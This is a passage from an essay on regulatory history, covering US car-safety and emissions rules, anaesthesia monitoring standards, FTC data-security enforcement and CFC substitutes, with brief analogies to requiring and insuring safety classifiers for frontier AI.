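The tests also differ in who has to act. British employers must make the comparison themselves, so a fall in price can change their duty at once, at least in principle. An American pollution or workplace standard stays the same until an agency rewrites it. US regulators have been writing car safety rules for sixty years, and that history shows how long a rewrite can take and what tends to prompt one.

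### From forcing technology to following it

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. The Act gave a new agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the power to set standards. Standards had to be "practicable", but Congress meant safety to come before cost. According to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, Congress also expected the agency to make carmakers pursue innovations they would otherwise have ignored.

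Carmakers fought these rules in court, and the agency lost six of the ten cases it litigated between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence from real roads that a safety device worked, but little existed for devices that hardly anybody had installed. Companies could also challenge a rule before anyone had tried to comply with it. Limits on exhaust fumes, which also forced carmakers to develop new equipment, fared better in court.

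The worst result of this was in truck brakes. In 1970 the agency announced that heavy vehicles would have to stop from 60 mph within 216 feet without locking their wheels. It expected manufacturers to use antilock brakes, which were common on commercial aircraft. After complaints it relaxed the distance several times, to 293 feet by 1976. The truck maker PACCAR had sued anyway, and in 1978 a federal appeals court held that the agency could not enforce the standard without better evidence that the brakes were reliable in use. One American supplier made about 180,000 antilock units a year before the ruling and about 500 a year by 1984.

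An American court asked for proof that only widespread use of antilock brakes could provide, but its ruling removed the main reason to use them in the United States. Manufacturers in Europe and Australia kept making them and had some 2.4 million units on the road by 1991. NHTSA relied on that experience for a new standard in 1995, and in 2009 it returned to roughly the stopping distance it had proposed in 1971.

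In 1972 a court struck down much of the first rule on passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. The court found the rule's crash test was not objective enough. The ruling left in place the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. Drivers hated the interlock, and Congress banned it in 1974, although safety campaigners estimated it might save 10,000 lives a year. The Reagan administration withdrew a later passive-restraint rule, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found the withdrawal unlawful, partly because officials had not explained why they couldn't just require airbags.

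Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's transportation secretary, issued a new rule that would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population made drivers wear seat belts. The rule gave carmakers extra credit for airbags. Ford chose to install them, newspapers reported on drivers who walked away from serious crashes, and buyers started to want them. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that airbags had been ready for mass use many years earlier, and that thousands of people died because of the delay. Price doesn't explain the timing very well. The federal auto safety agency later calculated that its dual-airbag requirement added about $397 to each car, far more than most of its standards did, and the obstacles that Mashaw and Harfst describe were a disputed test, angry drivers and a change of government.

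By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up ambitious rules and turned to recalling defective cars, which the courts supported. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, disputed this account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013, pointing out that the agency had kept issuing many rules. But by his own count, the average fell from 49 final-rule documents a year in the first decade to 19 in the next, and the count doesn't measure whether the rules made cars safer.

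After 2000, Congress pushed the agency to resume writing rules, and the agency adopted eight major ones between 2003 and 2013. All eight largely required equipment that manufacturers had already installed, had promised to install or could easily install. Carmakers therefore had little reason to sue, and one that did could hardly have argued that the equipment was impracticable.

In one of the eight, a cheap safeguard nearly lowered the standard. NHTSA wanted cars to warn drivers about underinflated tyres. Sensors in the tyres cost $66 a car. A cruder method, using the antilock brakes that most cars already had, cost $13 but caught only about half the cases. NHTSA estimated that the sensors would save 124 lives a year and the cruder method 79. The White House budget office, which carries out cost–benefit review, pressed for the cheaper option, and NHTSA agreed to allow it for three years.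 An appeals court struck the option out in 2003 because Congress had asked for a system that could tell when "a tire" was underinflated, which the cruder method failed to do about half the time.

### Electronic stability control

The agency estimated that the most valuable of the eight rules was the one requiring electronic stability control, a computerized system that brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), manufacturers had put it in about 29% of 2006 models and planned to reach 71% by 2011. The rule required it in virtually all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. NHTSA expected the system to prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes in cars and 59% of those in sport utility vehicles, and to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle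 on the road had it.

In its preliminary cost study, NHTSA put stability control at $111 for a vehicle that already had antilock brakes and $479 for one that needed both. The total was $985 million a year beyond what manufacturers already planned to spend. That averages about $200 for each of the 29% of vehicles that would otherwise have gone without the system, or $58, the figure Mashaw and Harfst cite, across all 17 million vehicles sold each year. The rule had no difficulty with cost–benefit review because its benefits were as high as $11.4 billion a year in the estimate that GAO, Congress's auditor, passed on to legislators.

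Manufacturers also had no difficulty meeting the standard. About 98% of existing stability-control systems already met its technical requirements, which NHTSA had based on the performance of 2006 models. The agency first proposed that 30% of new vehicles should comply in the first year of the phase-in, then raised this to 55% after seeing six manufacturers' production plans. Joan Claybrook, who led the consumer group Public Citizen, complained in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* (2007) that the agency was requiring less advanced systems than carmakers were already installing, and that this might discourage them from selling the better ones.

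The case fits the claim that regulators require what industry can already afford. It is less clear whether the requirement made much difference to safety.

### How much the rule added

NHTSA credited the rule with 1,547 to 2,534 of the lives saved each year, because it would raise the share of vehicles with stability control from 71% to 100%. Mashaw and Harfst object that this assumes carmakers would have stayed at 71% without the rule. Ford had already announced that it would put the system in all its vehicles. A company that left out a cheap device when most of its rivals included it would also have risked lawsuits over defective design. Mashaw and Harfst extend the adoption trend and estimate that the industry would have reached 100% without a mandate between 2012 and 2015.

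If this view is right, the benefit was temporary. Suppose that without the rule 29% of new vehicles would have lacked the system in 2012, and that this share would have fallen evenly to zero by 2015. The rule then equipped as many extra vehicles as it would have in two years at the full 29%. In a fleet of constant size, the lives saved each year equal the lives that one year's new vehicles save before they are scrapped, so two years' worth comes to roughly 3,100 to 5,100 lives in total. NHTSA's method instead counts up to 2,534 lives every year indefinitely. If the industry would have equipped all new vehicles by 2012 anyway, the rule would have added little beyond a faster start. Saving a few thousand lives is a very good result for a rule that hardly anybody opposed, but the rule achieved it by speeding up a change that was already under way.

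Stability control was fairly typical. In 2004 NHTSA identified 18 life-saving technologies in passenger cars that it associated with its standards. Carmakers had introduced all 18 before the standards required them, and 14 were in at least half of new cars by the time the standards took effect. (Nine of those 14 came from the agency's first set of standards, which Congress had told it to base on existing ones.)

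Defenders of such rules reply that the rules bring safety equipment to the last and cheapest models. Carmakers tend to introduce this equipment on expensive cars, and it spreads slowly to the rest. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), stability control and rear-view technology each reached only about 70% of vehicles while the agency just promoted them through its consumer ratings. This doesn't fully answer Mashaw and Harfst's argument, because adoption of both was still rising when NHTSA began requiring them.

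Heavy trucks are a better example. When NHTSA (2015) required stability control in truck tractors and large buses, it expected that without the rule only about 34% of new tractors would have the system in 2018. That was eleven years after the car rule, and nobody seriously doubted the technology's value. NHTSA had a reason to forecast low because it was justifying its own rule, but even if the forecast was far too low, many trucks would still have lacked the system.

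Waiting for the market can also make a rule look cheaper than it is. In 2007 Congress ordered a standard to stop drivers from reversing over children, but NHTSA thought the benefits too small for the cost and put off its final rule until 2014. Rear cameras were available on only 5% of cars in 2005 but were standard or optional on 85% by 2014, and the agency expected 73% of vehicles to have one by 2018 even without a rule. Since officials count only the costs that go beyond what firms would do anyway, the rule's added cost shrank as carmakers installed cameras voluntarily, and so did its added benefit.

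Despite their doubts, Mashaw and Harfst defend compulsory standards. They complain that the agency acts too late and asks for too little. Insurance researchers they cite estimated that a federal mandate could bring a crash-avoidance feature into general use up to six years sooner, and one estimate for collision warnings was fifteen years. Mashaw and Harfst also doubt that consumers would have come to care about safety features without the earlier regulation. Some devices will probably never sell without a mandate. A radio that exchanges warnings with other cars is useless to the first person who buys one, and few drivers would pay for a device that disables their phone.

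The case for a rule is strongest when a safeguard benefits people other than the buyer. A weapons classifier, for example, protects strangers but does little for the customer who pays to use the model.

### Automatic emergency braking

When NHTSA required automatic emergency braking in 2024, it said, in effect, that pedestrians don't choose the cars that hit them. The system's sensors detect an imminent crash, and a computer applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to install it voluntarily, and by 2022 about 90% of new light vehicles had it.

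The promise required little of the brakes. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). IIHS, a safety research institute that insurers fund, helped broker the agreement. The vast majority of crash deaths and injuries happen at more than 25 mph. Consumer Reports found that many of the systems were unreliable at higher speeds or at protecting pedestrians at night.

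The 2024 rule went much further, requiring cars by September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that this would save at least 362 lives and prevent about 24,000 injuries a year. The cost was $354 million a year, Fortune (2024) reported, or just under $1 million per life saved if the injuries are left out. Announcing the rule, a senior NHTSA official called the technology "mature enough to require", and many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided collisions in tests harder than the agency's existing ones. But this time the agency also required performance that many cars on sale did not reliably achieve.

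*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts that carmakers and their trade association petitioned for changes to the rule in June 2024, and that NHTSA granted only some of them. The association's president called the result "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive. The industry went back to court in January 2025, when the association sued. The new Trump administration began reviewing the rule, and the court put the case on hold a month later.

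On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests had shown that 2025 models still struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially odd because the same government department was hurrying to get driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking, onto the roads. The proposal is open for public comment, so the 2029 deadline stands for now.

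Eight days later, IIHS announced that the carmakers had kept the last part of their 2016 promise, which covered heavier pickups and vans. They have put basic automatic braking in nearly every new vehicle before any federal requirement to do so took effect. But they are resisting a required level of performance, and the low price of the basic system has done little to settle that dispute.

AI regulators could face the same division. A rule that every frontier developer must screen for weapons questions would probably meet little resistance from companies that already do so. A rule that the screen must stop a fixed share of determined attackers would be much harder to defend, because the agency would need evidence that other developers' screens could meet it. The truck-brake standard failed in 1978 for lack of evidence from actual use.

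## How a cheap measure passes from industry code to legal duty: anaesthesia and data security

A profession that requires its members to use a safeguard before any regulator does can sometimes supply the evidence from ordinary use that the truck-brake standard lacked. American anaesthetists came close to doing this in the 1980s. Their national society encouraged them to use a new oxygen monitor in October 1986, and by early 1989 hospital regulations in New York and New Jersey required it.

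### Harvard's monitoring standards

A patient under anaesthetic can suffer brain damage within minutes if the oxygen supply fails. In the early 1980s, some anaesthetists looked round the operating room only every five minutes or so, and a few left patients on a ventilator while they took a break. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts. In 1982, a national television documentary warned that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage.

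*From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports that Harvard's own malpractice insurer asked how many of these accidents doctors could have prevented. A committee that Eichhorn chaired reviewed old claims and in 1985 wrote a short list of compulsory practices. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and watch breathing and circulation continuously. Each ventilator needed an alarm in case a tube came loose. The committee's published account, *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), called the list "affordable in terms of effort and cost", and much of it required attention rather than money.

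The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar rules in October 1986 and deliberately called them "standards" instead of guidelines. A plaintiff's lawyer could now show the jury a rule that the doctor's own profession had written. Eichhorn thinks any doctor who wilfully ignored the standards and injured a patient was then certain to lose in court, which is a little strong, since the patient still had to prove that the lapse caused the injury.

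The society "encouraged" the use of two new instruments but did not yet require them. A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath. Eichhorn's report at the time, *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*, explains that the committee thought it impractical to insist on "very expensive" equipment. Its members also wondered whether the instruments performed consistently and whether manufacturers could make enough of them. One member, Ellison Pierce, predicted that every operating room in the country would have an oximeter by the end of 1988. The society made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and capnography later.

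### Who paid for the monitors

*Monitoring Seen Cost-Effective in Injury Prevention* (Ream, 1988) shows that an oximeter still cost $5,500 in 1988 and a capnograph $4,600. A full set of recommended monitors cost $22,500 for each operating room, or about $7,000 a year. That was far more than a stethoscope cost but much less than malpractice insurance. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* (Whitcher, Ream and colleagues, 1988) put premiums at $69,429 a year for each room, and assumed that better monitoring would prevent half the accidents and save roughly $35,000. The one-half was a judgment based on reviews of past injuries, but a fall of only about 10% in premiums would have covered the annual cost of the monitors.

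In 1987 Massachusetts approved insurance discounts of 15–20% for anaesthetists who promised to follow the society's standards and to use both instruments where appropriate. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists similar discounts in Alabama, Indiana and several other states, and in 1990 a Louisiana insurer made oximeters compulsory. At the 1988 Massachusetts premium of $20,210, a 20% discount saved about $4,000 a year, enough to pay for an oximeter in sixteen months. But hospitals usually bought the equipment, while the doctors received the discount.

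In New Jersey the insurers were much less help. The state's anaesthetists asked them in 1985 to write monitoring standards into their policies, but both main companies were reluctant, so the anaesthetists went to the state health department. Moss (1989), who led the campaign, describes in *New Jersey Enacts Anesthesia Standards* how they got the department's attention by suggesting that newspapers might like a story about its inaction. A series of accidents at one hospital then embarrassed the state. The hospital association protested at the cost of new equipment, and the campaigners answered with Whitcher and colleagues' figures. They also persuaded officials not to require computerised records and an expensive gas analyser, because the cost might have defeated the whole regulation.

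That regulation required more of hospitals than the stability-control rule required of carmakers. Of the first 31 hospitals that an equipment maker surveyed, only five would have met it, partly because many anaesthesia machines were obsolete. *The New Jersey Experience* (Moss, 1996) reports that hospitals replaced about 250 of the state's 500 machines. Price helped determine what went into the rule, but the rule still forced many hospitals to buy equipment they had not bought voluntarily.

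### Fewer accidents, and a trial that found no benefit

The early results looked excellent, but they rest on very few accidents. Eichhorn found eleven major accidents due solely to anaesthesia among over a million relatively healthy patients anaesthetised at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Only one happened after the 1985 standards. Islam and Auerbach point out in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that the difference was not statistically significant.

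Insurance claims fell too. In *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, Pierce (1989) reports that the Massachusetts insurer received 27 major claims for oxygen deprivation in the eighteen months to December 1986 and none in 1988. Turpin, however, gives the same insurer's average for 1975 to mid-1987 as six to eight such claims a year. Unless the two counted differently, the 27 came from an unusually bad period, and some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Harvard's premiums dropped by a third in 1989. Eichhorn treats falling premiums as a form of proof, since actuaries don't lower them without reason. But premiums fall when claims fall, whatever the cause, and Pierce concedes that better training and better doctors may have contributed.

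Researchers in Denmark randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without an oximeter. Staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen in 7.9% of patients, against 0.4% without, and gave more oxygen in response. Yet 10% of the monitored patients had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and about 1% of each group died in hospital. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), a report for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed this trial and four smaller ones and found no evidence that oximetry changed the outcome for patients. In the Danish trial, though, 18% of the anaesthetists said that an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event, and 80% felt safer with one.

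The trial is good evidence that oximeters don't prevent many ordinary complications, because it was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 9.5% to 8%. But it was far too small to show whether they prevent the rare disasters that led Harvard to write its standards. Eight of the eleven Harvard accidents looked preventable, which is fewer than one in 100,000 patients. At that rate, about 0.1 accidents would be expected among the 10,490 Danish patients without oximeters. Even at Whitcher and colleagues' much higher estimate of 1.5 paid claims per 10,000 anaesthetics, only one or two would be expected in that group.

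A benefit too small for any practicable trial to confirm can still justify a cheap device. Suppose an oximeter lasts five years in a room that handles a thousand operations a year. It then costs $1.10 per operation, leaving out upkeep and false alarms. If it prevents one death or serious brain injury in 100,000 operations, avoiding each one costs $110,000. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990) reported a median payment of $200,000 for breathing-related claims, and a life is worth more than that. Hand's test would therefore require the oximeter, but not if it cost a hundred times as much.

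The legal system can accept very little proof when a measure is cheap, harmless and easy to understand. The evidence that persuaded anaesthetists was mostly of the kind that lawyers put before juries. Experts read the files of past injuries and judged that a monitor would have given timely warning in 72% of the breathing-related claims. Such reviews have no control group, and the reviewers know how each case ended. Federal judges had demanded far better evidence from NHTSA before letting it enforce the truck-brake standard, perhaps because the agency was imposing that rule on an unwilling industry, whereas the anaesthetists were mostly setting rules for themselves.

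Once oximetry became a duty, it became very hard to test. Pedersen and colleagues found no randomised trial published after 2006, and they doubt that anyone will run another large one, because many anaesthetists now refuse to work without an oximeter. If the profession had chosen a useless device, it might never have found out. Eichhorn thinks it highly unlikely that the anaesthetists' society will ever write another detailed "standard of care", partly because of how such a document can be used in court.

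### How the FTC came to expect reasonable security

In data security, industry practice became legal duty largely through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC may act against "unfair" business practices. As Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015) explains, a practice is unfair if it is likely to injure consumers substantially, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. No statute specified how this test applied to computer networks. The FTC began filing complaints against companies that had lost customers' data, and by 2015 it had brought dozens. Most companies settled, so few judges examined the FTC's reasoning.

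Cost enters the test through the last requirement. A company that skips a precaution saves money and may pass the saving on, which counts as a benefit. If the precaution is nearly free, there is little saving to weigh against the injury. The FTC has said that its approach depends partly on "the cost of available tools to improve security and reduce vulnerabilities" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2015).

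Wyndham, a hotel group, fought the FTC's complaint about its data security. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken details of more than 619,000 payment cards, which thieves used for $10.6 million of fraud. Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* summarises the complaint, which accused Wyndham of failing to use "readily available" measures such as firewalls and encryption (scrambling data so that a thief can't read it) and of allowing passwords that were easy to guess. The card companies had required most of these protections since 2004 in their own code, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. They and the banks had a financial interest in security because they often bore the cost of fraud.

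In August 2015 a federal appeals court rejected Wyndham's argument that the FTC had never told anyone which measures it expected. According to Alston & Bird's *Third Circuit Affirms FTC's Authority to Regulate Data Security*, the court held that the words of the statute alone told companies that the relevant inquiry "is a cost-benefit analysis". National Law Review's *Third Circuit Says FTC Can Regulate Corporate Cybersecurity Policies* adds that the judges thought Wyndham should have seen the danger at least after the second break-in, and could have read a guidebook that the FTC published in 2007. They did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unreasonable, and the company settled that December. The case was also an easy one because the FTC was accusing Wyndham of having next to no security, and a company with mediocre security would have had a better argument.

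### Why the FTC began to name particular measures

The FTC had less success against LabMD, a small medical laboratory. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC said that LabMD could have fixed its security cheaply, and ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 another federal appeals court threw out the order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was unfair, but objected that the order did not specify what the company had to do, so no court could decide whether it had complied.

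The price of the missing precautions did not affect that ruling. The word "reasonable" is usefully flexible in a statute, but it proved too vague to enforce in an order to a particular company. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders. In 2021 it also rewrote its Safeguards Rule, which covers mortgage brokers, tax preparers, car dealers that arrange loans and other financial businesses outside banking. The rule now explicitly requires companies to encrypt customers' information and to use multi-factor authentication, so that anyone who logs in to their systems must give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Some companies complained of the expense, and the FTC replied that affordable products were available.

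Those requirements took effect in June 2023 and still apply in 2026. New York's financial regulator has required multi-factor authentication for remote access since the late 2010s, and in November 2025 it extended the duty to nearly everyone who uses a regulated company's systems. Neither set of rules covers hotels such as Wyndham, so the FTC still has to argue from the general idea of unfairness if a hotel leaves its data unencrypted. Encryption was already "readily available" at the time of the Wyndham break-ins, but the FTC's rule for financial companies didn't explicitly require it until about fifteen years later, after the agency had lost in court.

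A rule that names a measure can still allow alternatives that are at least as good. New York's hospital code required "a pulse oximeter or superior equipment", according to Lees (1988), in *New York State Regulations To Be Implemented*. The Safeguards Rule lets a company replace multi-factor authentication with controls that are at least as secure, if the person in charge of its security approves them in writing. An AI rule could likewise require a particular kind of classifier or anything that performs as well in the same tests.

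### What moved these measures into law

Oximetry and encryption were both affordable, and they shared several other features. Inspectors could check for either one. A professional society, the card companies or an agency could write the requirement down. Accidents or thefts had made the danger public, and somebody stood to save money if others adopted the measure. The New Jersey rule suggests that this saving matters less than the other features, since the rule passed without the insurers taking an active part. LabMD suggests that naming the measure matters a great deal, at least once a regulator has to go to court.

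Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, expects AI to follow a similar path. If the government rewards AI companies for safety work through tax credits, public contracts and prizes, their voluntary practices may become the "reasonable care" that courts expect of everyone. Arbel points to the nuclear industry, which founded its own standards body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But Arbel says AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a simple device that plainly works. A weapons classifier is probably the closest equivalent, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one place where such a measure could be written down. AI has also not yet had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, so one of the usual reasons for acting is missing.

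### Whether insurers could do this for AI

Insurance might supply some of the missing pressure before a disaster happens. The standard worry is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a customer, charge more for risky conduct, refuse cover to anyone who omits a precaution, or pay for safety research. Critics such as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected cases in which insurers instead underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged box-ticking that reduced liability rather than harm.

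Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could do the most good where ordinary market pressure is weakest, in catastrophes that injure people other than the customer. Frontier AI fits that description. A developer can lose no more than its own assets, it pays the full cost of safety research that its rivals can then copy, and it is racing them for customers. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

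An insurer covering the whole loss could cut a developer's premium by the $50 million a year that the invented classifier is worth. The developer would install the classifier for $10 million to get that discount, but not for $240 million. The insurer would be applying Hand's formula in advance when it set the premium, which is roughly what the Massachusetts discounts did for oximeters.

But malpractice insurers had decades of claims to work from, and could see within a few years whether monitored patients were doing better. An AI insurer would have a handful of customers and no past catastrophes to learn from, and the models it covered would change every few months. It would have to estimate probabilities from tests and from experts who disagree widely. An insurer that underestimates the risk will sell cheap cover and ask for few precautions, and nobody will notice the mistake until the insurer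 faces claims it can't pay.

Trout does not expect a suitable market to appear without government help, and proposes requiring the few largest developers to buy cover for catastrophes alone from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. Members of a mutual pay for one another's losses, so each would have a reason to insist that the others run a good classifier. Trout would forbid pure captives, insurers that a single company owns to cover only itself. The Harvard example is slight evidence against being too suspicious of self-insurance, since Harvard's own insurer started the inquiry into anaesthesia accidents. But that insurer covered nine hospitals and was already paying large claims.

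Those payments would be the hardest part of the anaesthesia case for AI insurers to reproduce. Liability insurers care about a precaution because courts make their customers pay when it is missing, and no court has yet found an AI developer's safeguards inadequate. A law could require insurance against catastrophes, but unless it also specified when developers must pay for the damage, insurers would have little reason to care whether developers installed a classifier.

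## The view that the legal demand must come first

Stability control, oximeters and encryption all worked before an American regulator required them. People who want the law to act first accept this, but reply that such examples leave out the safeguards nobody developed because nobody had to. Safeguards that mostly protect strangers are the most likely to go undeveloped, since customers have little reason to pay for them. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that drivers would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars and that government therefore had to shape the market. That year Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90%, a target it deliberately set beyond what existing technology could achieve.

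### The 90% cut in car exhaust

Earlier American laws, passed in 1965 and 1967, let officials set only exhaust limits that carmakers were already able to meet. Progress was slow, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay it. The cabinet secretary in charge had testified in 1967 that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand", as Judge Leventhal (1973) recalled in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*.

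The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 put the legal demand before the technology. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models, and to stay that clean for 50,000 miles. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Congress based these figures on health, not cost. The only relief was a one-year suspension, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant if carmakers had tried in good faith and effective technology was still not available.

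Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in 1972, and the EPA gathered results from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and only if the agency ignored some bad readings that it blamed on engine faults. None had met them after 50,000 miles. The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system in which a metal such as platinum helps burn off the pollutants. Several companies had built prototypes, but nobody had mass-produced the type that cars would need, and the lead in ordinary petrol ruined the converters.

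William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the suspension anyway. His staff multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to predict its emissions at 50,000. For Ford's cars the average factors were 0.80 and 0.83, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used a factor of 2.5, so its method would have predicted about three times the emissions from the same starting point. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of converter. The EPA took a GM car with no converter and calculated how it would perform with one that others had tested mainly on Fords.

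The carmakers went to court, where Leventhal rejected General Motors' argument that a technology was "available" only if it already existed when a company applied. He ruled that the EPA could rely on a prediction of what engineers would achieve in the time left, but had not shown, as it was required to, that its prediction was reliable.

Leventhal also compared the two mistakes the EPA might make. Granting an unnecessary delay would make the air slightly dirtier for a while, but refusing a necessary one could in theory shut down an industry that supported about one American job in seven. Leventhal was sure the EPA would never let that happen and would instead relax the limits at the last minute, which would hurt the best-prepared company most. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and because cleaner cars at that time accelerated and started less well, Ford could have ended up selling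 worse cars than its unprepared rival. In February 1973 the court told the EPA to reconsider.

### The converter arrives

*Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, which the Senate Committee on Public Works published in 1973, reprints the ruling Ruckelshaus made that April. The evidence had improved a good deal in eleven months. Six General Motors cars had now completed 50,000 miles; three met the limits and two came close. Ruckelshaus thought models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. He worried mainly about production, because the industry would have to make and install some ten million converters in the first year. Two suppliers of converter parts shared this worry, although a delay would reduce their sales.

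Ruckelshaus therefore granted the year's suspension but set interim limits. Nationwide, new cars could emit only about half as much as 1974 models, a limit he thought most could meet without a converter. In California, where about a tenth of new cars were sold, he set limits that would require one. This would give carmakers a year's practice at producing converters before they had to fit them everywhere.

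Forecasts of the cost had also fallen. In January 1972 the National Academy of Sciences expected the 1975 equipment to add $214 to the price of a car, compared with the system on recent models. By February 1973 it expected about $160, including $57 for the converter. Chrysler meanwhile told newspaper readers that the rules could cost them $1,300, but that figure covered five years of owning and driving a car, including extra fuel. Mobil, an oil company, called the federal limits a "$66 billion mistake". *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reproduces both advertisements and reports that Chrysler was spending only 10–16% as much on emissions research as General Motors or Ford.

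Carmakers fitted converters to about 85% of 1975 models, far more than Ruckelshaus had required. They did so partly because an oil embargo had made drivers care about fuel use. Other ways of cleaning the exhaust wasted petrol, whereas a converter let engineers tune the engine for economy. Depending on the estimate, the buyer of a 1975 car saved between $65 and $310 overall on fuel and maintenance. The EPA had also arranged for petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, without which the converters would soon have failed. No carmaker could have arranged that alone, which is one of the better reasons to think the legal demand had to come first.

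Congress delayed the full limits again. The limit for unburned fuel took effect in 1980 and the limit for carbon monoxide in 1981, with exemptions for about a third of petrol cars in the first two years. Congress loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams a mile to 1.0, and federal rules did not return to 0.4 until 1994, eighteen years after the original deadline. So cost and technical difficulty affected the standard by delaying it, but most new cars still had a converter within five years of the 1970 law.

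It is harder to show that the law made clean cars cheap. The later estimates that Chen and colleagues collected cover the whole emission-control system, not just the converter. They put it at roughly $875 to $1,350 a car in 1981, in 2002 dollars. The cost had risen as the limits tightened, and it fell only slightly between 1981 and 1994, when they hardly changed. The law got a working safeguard into mass production at a price that buyers could bear, but nothing like the 24-fold fall in the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers followed. (No law specifically required those classifiers, which is some evidence against the view that safeguards need a legal demand to become cheap.)

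The exhaust limits survived a court defeat like the one that ended the first truck-brake standard. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, discuss an explanation by David Gerard and Lester Lave, who compared the exhaust rules with the airbag mandate. The highway safety agency could postpone its deadlines, but the EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay, so carmakers had more reason to take the EPA's deadlines seriously. Lee and his co-authors think the technologies also differed in difficulty. Their earlier research, which measured innovation by patents, suggested that the exhaust rules increased inventive work on emission control.

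### Substitutes before and after the Montreal Protocol

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foam and solvents. People disagree about whether governments could agree on the treaty because industry already had substitutes, or whether industry developed the substitutes because governments had agreed, and the answer depends on the product.

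Cheap substitutes for spray cans existed before the treaty only because American agencies had banned CFCs from most spray cans in the late 1970s. Lee and colleagues credit the restrictions on aerosols with producing new propellants, as well as pumps that cost less than the systems they replaced.

The main substitute for CFCs in cooling, HFC-134a, reached the market after the treaty. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) draws on James Hammitt's research about this compound. In 1986 nobody could produce it commercially, and the American government's cost analysis did not anticipate that it could replace the CFC used in refrigeration. From 1991 most new American car air conditioners contained it. Two other compounds that the analysis had not anticipated replaced CFCs in important kinds of foam. Replacing CFC solvents depended less on new chemicals,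 since many users switched to other solvents and blends or changed their processes to use less solvent.

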